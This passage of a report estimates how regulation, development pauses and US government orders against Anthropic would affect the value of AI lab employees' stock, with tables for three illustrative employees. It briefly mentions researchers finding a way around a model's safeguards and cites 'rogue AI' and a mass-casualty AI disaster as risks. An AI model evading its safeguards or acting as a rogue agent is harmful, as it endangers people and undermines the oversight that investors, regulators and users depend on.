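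| Limit on selling | Six months out of the EU | $5 billion | 0.3% | $34,000 |
| Limit on selling | Permanent loss of the EU | $126 billion to $251 billion | 8% to 17% | $830,000 to $1.7 million |
| Limit on training | 60 to 90 days' wait every generation | $180 billion to $260 billion | 12% to 17% | $1.2 million to $1.7 million |

### Could rules make the labs richer?

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, thinks Anthropic wants regulation because the company would profit from it. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he repeated the charge in June 2026 (quoted in Newcomer and Dotan, 2026, *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*). Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

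The charge rests on a sound economic idea. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on small companies. If every lab had to spend $200 million a year, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, 6% of xAI's estimated revenue, and 40% for a lab with $500 million in revenue. Some smaller labs would give up, and their customers would have to buy from someone else.

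Anthropic wouldn't need to win many of those customers to offset the $1.7 billion cost of compliance. The rules would only have to make the rest of its business 0.13% more valuable.

In October 2025, Amodei told Sacks in reply that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. The rules Anthropic supports also exempt small developers. Its June 2026 proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of the computing used), and only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

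Those thresholds spare start-ups most of the burden, but a mid-sized lab just above the line would pay the full cost out of much smaller revenue than the largest labs have. Still, OpenAI and Google, the rivals that could take most of Anthropic's business, can afford compliance as easily as Anthropic can, so a law that only adds paperwork would hardly change the competition among the three.

Newcomer and Dotan think Anthropic is sincere, citing its long record of worrying about AI. They also argue that its stance has been good for business because it helps the company recruit and keep the best researchers. Anthropic would get that benefit from asking for rules even if no legislature passed any. Its sincerity also wouldn't change how a rule affected its share price.

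### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Economists have used the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, to test the idea that rules help large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

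By the end of 2018, however, the number of suppliers and market concentration had both returned to roughly their starting levels, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

GDPR did more lasting damage to small app makers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half.

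The GDPR's effect on profits is the most relevant result for shareholders. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimates that companies exposed to the law lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while the largest showed no significant gain or loss. Google and Facebook seem to have been spared, but Sacks's argument requires them to have gained. A law can increase a big company's market share without increasing its profits.

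This result for advertising companies may not apply to AI labs, because hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model even without regulation, so strict rules would drive out fewer small rivals. But Rolfes gives evidence that free open-weight models are catching up, and a law that made those models harder to release would protect the big labs' profit margins from their cheapest competition.

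A law would do much less to stop Chinese labs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). American law can bar US companies from using a Chinese model, but it can't raise the cost of selling that model in Brazil or India.

### Would mild rules prevent harsh ones?

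Avoiding a disaster could bring a large financial benefit. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy, and says it can affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation.

If an AI system killed many people, governments might ban frontier training for years. A ten-year pause would take about 47% off Anthropic's share price. A safety law that made such a pause five percentage points less likely would therefore be worth

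0.05 × 47% = 2.4%

of the share price, or about twenty times the $1.7 billion cost of complying. The benefit would go to every lab, because an accident at one could bring a ban on all of them. This gives Anthropic's staff a financial reason to want rules for OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff a reason to want rules for Anthropic.

Rules might also reassure customers. A bank may be more willing to let an AI agent move money if a regulator has inspected the agent. It is hard to say how much this reassurance is worth, since customers have been buying AI very quickly without inspections.

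A mild law could also make a long pause more likely, because once a regulator exists, with staff and legal powers, a government can tighten its rules quickly. Under Amodei's own proposal, the agency could lengthen the wait between models. If setting up the regulator made a ten-year pause five percentage points more likely, shareholders would lose 2.4% instead of gaining it. Whether a mild law helps or hurts employees financially depends mostly on whether it raises or lowers the chance of a pause overall, since the cost of compliance is too small to decide it.

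Nuclear power is a partial precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year and made existing plants install costly changes. The industry's already powerful regulator had not prevented the accident. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before 1979, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline.

### What the labs disclose and lobby for

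Neither lab acts as if regulation were simply good for its owners. Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings about the cost of regulation, and press accounts of it mention nothing about regulation raising profits by weakening competition. This is weak evidence, because the risk section of a prospectus isn't meant to list potential benefits.

Lobbying is somewhat more informative, because it takes money and uses up political goodwill. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass harm and let the state sue them if they failed to. The governor vetoed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Newcomer and Dotan write that this has alienated some of the company's employees.

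Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year. The two labs sell similar products and depend on similar expectations of future AI, so the same law should affect their share prices similarly. Since they lobbied differently, either their managers disagree about whether mild rules lead to harsh ones, or at least one lab is motivated by something besides its share price.

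Political spending on AI regulation is too small to show whether strict rules would lower or raise the value of employees' stock. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, launched with more than $100 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors stricter rules. A lab worth $1 trillion would rationally spend $100 million to avoid losing even 0.01% of its value.

### When the government turns against one lab

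So far, the US government has restricted Anthropic more through orders aimed at the company than through general laws. Such orders are a separate risk for employees, because they can hurt one lab and help its rivals.

#### The Pentagon's designation

In February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that limit how the military can use Claude.

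Anthropic sued in March, and its executives described the likely damage in court filings. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Military work made up only a small part of that. The main fear was that defence contractors and other companies would drop Claude to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, and both sell to the Pentagon.

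Some customers pulled back. One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million. The dispute also disrupted about $180 million worth of negotiations with financial institutions. A $15 million contract was on hold, and another customer halved a $10 million one. These amounts total about $300 million, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

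The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annual revenue. If Rao was right and the company permanently lost $3 billion of revenue a year, its value would fall by $66 billion, or 4.4%, at that multiple. But Rao was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly, and so had reason to stress the harm.

The designation did no obvious damage to the company's revenue or valuation. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and the valuation more than doubled between February and May. Sales might have grown faster without the designation, but a loss of a few billion dollars would be hard to detect in a company growing that fast.

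Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September the appeals court upheld the designation, with one of three judges dissenting, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

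Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers would probably have gained customers who left Anthropic. The employees may have feared that the government would treat their own companies the same way next.

#### The June export order

On 12 June Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. It did this to be sure of complying with a Commerce Department order to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic believed the government had issued the order after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

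Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon researchers found the weakness and took it to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells rival models. Anthropic called the problem minor and said competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information.

The government later lifted the restrictions. Like the designation, they had no visible effect on the company's value, which was higher in July than in May, at least on the thinly traded secondary market. The order came only days after Fable's release, so most customers could return to the models they had used the week before.

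A lasting order would cost far more. If Anthropic lost all its business outside the United States, about a third of the total, its value would fall by roughly $420 billion, or 28%, more than under any of the general rules in the table. A 5% chance of such an order would lower the share price by 1.4%, which is more than the cost of compliance, the largest EU fine and another settlement with authors combined.

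If the government restricted only Anthropic, OpenAI's staff could gain as foreign customers switched to OpenAI. But David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. He also said foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Both effects would lower the value of every US lab.

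#### The cost of asking for rules

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It might face investigations or enforcement that similar companies do not, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

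Anthropic expects to keep speaking out and supporting political groups anyway, so its employees can lose money because the company asks for strict rules, even if those rules are never adopted. The company also warns that measures like the June order could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

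Nolan includes nationalisation among the political risks. The US constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so employees would receive something for their shares. But if officials had already barred the company from its main markets, a court might set the fair price far below $83.

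## How much would an individual employee lose?

If Anthropic's share price fell 30%, an early employee might lose about $20 million after tax, someone hired in 2024 about $7 million, and someone hired in late 2026 about $160,000. The first two would still have enough to live on without working. The recent hire would lose the smallest share of their wealth, about 22%, but is the only one who might have to change their plans.

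### Three illustrative employees

These three people are illustrations, based where possible on reported pay and awards.

The early hire joined in 2021 and has 1.5 million vested options at a strike price of 10 cents. The strike price is a guess, but it barely affects the options' value at a share price of $83. They are worth $124 million before tax, which puts this person among the 400 or more early hires with at least $100 million. The early hire also sold about $18 million of stock before the listing and kept $10 million after tax. For comparison, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

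The 2024 hire joined in the middle of that year and has 500,000 options at Anthropic's average strike price of $2.91. At that price, the shares were worth $1.46 million when the options were granted. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, which uses self-reported data, puts stock awards at $250,000 a year for a senior engineer and $426,404 for a lead, or $1.0 million to $1.7 million over four years. Those figures are from 2026, and awards in 2024 may have been different.

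Anthropic appears to have split each share into ten before it listed, so the original grant would have been for about 50,000 options. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the seven founders' stock at about $99 billion at the last private price. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. These figures imply a price of $58.90 a share, a tenth of the $589.01 that investors paid in May.

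The recent hire joined in November 2026 with 12,000 RSUs, none of them vested. They are worth $996,000 at the offer price, or $249,000 for each of the four years of vesting. The salary is $320,000, which is InterviewPal's figure for a senior engineer. Zero G Talent's *Software Engineer at Anthropic* lists the same amount as the bottom of the typical range in mid-level job postings.

| | Early hire | 2024 hire | Recent hire |
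|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 1,500,000 options | 500,000 options | 12,000 RSUs |
| Strike price | $0.10 | $2.91 | None |
| Vested | All | About 62% | None |
| Stock before tax, at $83 | $124.4 million | $40.0 million | $996,000 |
| Stock after 45% tax | $68.4 million | $22.0 million | $548,000 |
| Savings outside Anthropic | $10 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Total wealth | $78.4 million | $22.5 million | $748,000 |

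With n as the number of options or RSUs, S as the share price, K as the strike and t as the tax rate, total wealth is

savings + (1 − t) × n × (S − K)

At this tax rate, each employee loses 55 cents for every dollar their stock falls in value. The totals include unvested stock.

### The losses

The table below uses four falls in share price: 3% for a single 90-day wait by every lab, 11% for a one-year joint pause, 30% for a three-year joint pause, and 60% for a lab that loses its lead or faces a prolonged ban. The 60% is an assumption, and the other three are estimates of how much the frontier-dependent part of a lab's value would fall. Anthropic also has cash and existing products, so its share price would probably fall by less in those three cases, about 2%, 8% and 25%. The table therefore somewhat overstates the loss from a joint pause.

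| Price fall | Employee | Loss after tax | Share of wealth lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, to $80.51 | Early hire | $2.1 million | 2.6% | $76.3 million |
| | 2024 hire | $685,000 | 3.0% | $21.8 million |
| | Recent hire | $16,000 | 2.2% | $731,000 |
| 11%, to $73.87 | Early hire | $7.5 million | 9.6% | $70.9 million |
| | 2024 hire | $2.5 million | 11% | $20.0 million |
| | Recent hire | $60,000 | 8.1% | $688,000 |
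| 30%, to $58.10 | Early hire | $20.5 million | 26% | $57.9 million |
| | 2024 hire | $6.8 million | 30% | $15.7 million |
| | Recent hire | $164,000 | 22% | $583,000 |
| 60%, to $33.20 | Early hire | $41.1 million | 52% | $37.3 million |
| | 2024 hire | $13.7 million | 61% | $8.8 million |
| | Recent hire | $329,000 | 44% | $419,000 |

Anthropic's stock has already traded at some of these prices. It touched $73.85 in the week after the listing, almost exactly the price in the 11% row, and a 30% fall would return it to roughly its May price. But the November low lasted only a few days, and most employees couldn't have sold much at that price. A fall caused by a long pause could last until the lock-up ends.

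### Who depends on the share price most?

In dollars, the early hire loses three times as much as the 2024 hire from any given fall, and 125 times as much as the recent hire.

The 2024 hire has the largest share of wealth tied to the company, with only 2% outside it. The early hire has 13% outside because of the earlier sale, and the recent hire has 27%. The recent hire's percentage depends on whether unvested RSUs count as wealth. If they don't, the recent hire has $200,000 both before and after the fall.

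For living standards, a common rule of thumb is that people can spend about 3% of their savings each year without running out. After a 60% fall, the early hire could still spend $1.1 million a year. The 2024 hire could spend $265,000 a year instead of $676,000, which is a large drop but still enough to retire on. (This assumes that they stay until all their options vest.)

The recent hire still needs a salary whatever happens to the stock. A 30% fall would lower their yearly pay, including RSUs, from $569,000 to about $494,000, and a 60% fall to about $420,000. That is still a very high income, but the 60% fall would cost them $329,000, which is more than a 20% deposit on a $1.5 million home.

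*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. In that case, the early hire would have $10 million left, the 2024 hire $500,000 and the recent hire $200,000. The 2024 hire would have lost 98% of their wealth and gone from never needing to work again to needing a job.

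### Does losing 30% hurt a rich person as much?

The simplest standard formula for how an extra dollar matters less to richer people is logarithmic utility, in which a person with wealth W has satisfaction

U(W) = ln W

If they lose 30% of their wealth, the change is

ln(0.7 × W) − ln W = ln 0.7 = −0.357

W cancels out, so the loss of satisfaction is the same at every level of wealth. Someone who drops from $3 million to $2.1 million loses as much satisfaction as someone who drops from $40 million to $28 million, even though the first loses $900,000 and the second loses $12 million. To remove a 10% chance of this loss, each would pay 3.5% of their wealth, which is $105,000 for the first person and $1.4 million for the second.

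That may overstate how much the richer person minds. With $28 million left, they can still buy a house, pay for their children's education and never work again, while the other person may have been counting on the lost $900,000 for one of those things. The formula −1/W, used earlier to value stock that employees can't sell, captures some of this difference. Under it, the 30% loss hurts the person with $3 million about 13 times as much as the person with $40 million.

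Neither formula comes from evidence about lab employees, and some rich people have uses for another $12 million. Someone who plans to give most of their money away may care about the last million as much as the first, because it can help as many people. Others measure themselves against colleagues who have more. So it's reasonable to think the 2024 hire would feel a 30% fall less than the percentage suggests, but it's hard to say how much less.

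### Who could lose more than these three?

#### People with options near the current price

On 3 December the shares closed at $119.68, so an option with a strike price of $83 would have been worth $36.68 if exercised that day. An 11% fall in the share price would remove 36% of that gain, and a 30% fall would remove 98%. Few Anthropic employees seem to hold such options, given the low average strike price, but they could be more common at a lab that still pays new staff in options.

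#### People who joined recently

An early employee's options would still be very valuable after a crash. At $33.20 a share, the 2024 hire's stock would be worth 11 times its value on the grant date, while the recent hire's would be worth 60% less than the company promised. A new employee whose award Anthropic had set at the $119.68 price would be even worse off, because a return to the offer price alone would cut the award's value by 31%.

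But new employees can leave more easily. The recent hire has spent only a few weeks earning the RSUs and could take a similar job elsewhere, unless the slowdown had lowered pay at every lab.

#### People who borrowed or owe tax

Suppose the 2024 hire exercised 300,000 vested options when the shares were worth $83 each, and kept the shares. The strike price and tax would total $11.7 million, which the employee would have to borrow. The table compares this employee with one who left the same options unexercised.

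| Share price | Exercised with a loan | Left unexercised, after tax |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $13.2 million | $13.2 million |
| $58.10 (down 30%) | $5.7 million | $9.1 million |
| $33.20 (down 60%) | −$1.7 million | $5.0 million |

Both have the same wealth at $83. The borrower has already paid tax on the higher price, so they bear the full fall in price themselves. Selling at a loss would bring some tax relief, but US law lets people deduct only $3,000 of such losses a year from ordinary income. The borrower has much more to fear from a long pause than a colleague with the same number of shares and no debt.

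### Future pay and jobs

The losses in the main table cover only stock that employees already have. Future awards could reduce these losses or add to them. Companies usually set awards in dollars, so after a 30% fall in the share price, a new $250,000 award would contain 43% more shares. But if labs competed less for researchers during a pause, they might offer smaller awards. If Anthropic halved the recent hire's new yearly awards from $250,000 to $125,000 for three years, the hire would lose $206,000 after tax, more than the $164,000 lost from the fall in the share price.

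Losing a job would cost even more. The 2024 hire would forfeit about 187,500 unvested options, worth $8.3 million after tax at $83 a share. The recent hire would forfeit almost everything, while the early hire would lose only a salary.

A short pause needn't lead to layoffs. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it moved more than 100 people to safety and security work. In a three-year pause, a lab whose revenue had stopped growing might need fewer people to build models, and investors would press it to cut costs.

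If employees expect to keep working, their future salaries count as wealth too. At a 5% discount rate, $200,000 a year after tax for 20 years is worth about $2.5 million today. Adding that brings the recent hire's total to $3.2 million. A 30% fall in the share price would then reduce the recent hire's wealth by only 5%, though the 2024 hire would still lose 27%.

### Money promised to charity

Charities would bear some of these losses. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock was worth $112 billion at the offer price. If the founders honor the pledge, a 30% fall in the share price would cost charities about $34 billion.

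The founders could still change their minds. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when to give, how much at a time, or to whom.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate donation programme, in which the company matches their gifts with its own stock. Canelakes reports that it adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer employees. The newer match covers up to 25% of an employee's equity grant, according to Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. People who joined earlier could pledge up to half of theirs.

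TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, valued at $95 a share, which the company would match with another $53 billion. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to one, so most of the pledged stock must come from employees with the better matching terms. At the offer price, the staff's pledges would be worth $20 billion, nearly 9% of the value of all employee awards.

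Suppose the 2024 hire pledged a quarter of their stock at three to one.

| Effect of a 30% price fall | No pledge | A quarter pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's loss after tax | $6.8 million | $5.1 million |
| Share of the employee's own wealth lost | 30% | 30% |
| Charities' loss | None | $12.5 million |

The pledge reduces the employee's own loss in dollars, but not as a proportion of what they keep. It also gives an employee who cares about the charities a new reason to want a high share price, because the company's match means the charities lose more than the employee's own donation loses when the price falls. The employee can therefore have an unselfish financial reason to oppose a pause. This reason might not apply to someone who gives to AI safety groups, if a pause would do more for safety than the money would.

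Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring, so they can't yet protect those donations from a fall in the share price. Once the stock is in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants, the employee can't take it back. But these funds have no yearly minimum for grants, so charities may wait much longer for the money.

Anthropic's own giving can also reduce the value of employees' shares. The company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The stock reached $123.18 on 3 December. Issuing another 2% in new shares would reduce the value of each employee's holding by about 2%, as much as Anthropic's stock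 would probably lose if every lab waited 90 days.

### What an AI disaster would cost the same people

An AI disaster could destroy the value of the stock and might also kill the people who own it. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance of a disaster that makes Anthropic's shares worthless. If a one-year joint pause lowered the shares' value by 11%, it would have to reduce that chance to about 10% for the employee to break even. Few people would expect a single year to help that much, so the pause looks like a bad deal if the employee considers only the stock.

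The calculation changes once it includes the employee's own risk of dying. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million, based on how much people pay to avoid small risks. At that rate, cutting someone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $130,000. The one-year pause costs the recent hire $60,000, so it would be worthwhile for them if it lowered that risk by about half a percentage point.

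The same pause costs the 2024 hire $2.5 million, but richer people pay more for safety. If the amount they would pay rises in proportion to wealth, the 2024 hire would need a risk reduction of about 0.6 percentage points to make up for the loss, almost the same as the recent hire. These figures apply evidence about tiny risks to much larger ones, and they leave out how much people care about everyone else. They give no reason to support a pause to someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill them, or that a pause would make no difference. But for an employee who takes the danger seriously, even a purely selfish calculation can favour a pause.

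### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 in a later count by SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI.

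The signatories included people with a great deal to lose, such as Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. If a one-year pause lowered Anthropic's share price by 11% from $83, Amodei's stock would lose about $2.2 billion in value, including over $400 million from the part he would keep after giving away 80%.

The letter is evidence that many people will publicly support preparing for something that could cost them a lot of money. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept the loss itself. They asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's supporting statement also puts the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

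Signing also cost each person very little. If the letter made a one-year joint pause one percentage point more likely, the 2024 hire's expected loss would be $25,000. Each of the 1,134 signatures would account for about $22 of that. Signing probably carried little career risk either, since both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter.

The signatories asked for joint action, which would cost them less than if their own lab waited alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Under the earlier estimates of Anthropic's share price, a one-year wait would cost the 2024 hire about $1.7 million if every lab waited, and at least $3 million if Anthropic waited alone. The loss from waiting alone could reach $16 million if the company never regained its lead.

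The letter also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Some signatories may have been worried about their own safety, or about an accident that would bring much harsher rules, so even those who signed sincerely weren't necessarily accepting a financial loss. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up only about one in eight of the two companies' staff.

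Resigning over safety would cost employees with unvested stock much more. At the offer price, the 2024 hire would give up unvested stock worth $8.3 million after tax, and the recent hire $548,000. The early hire would give up none, because all of their options have vested.
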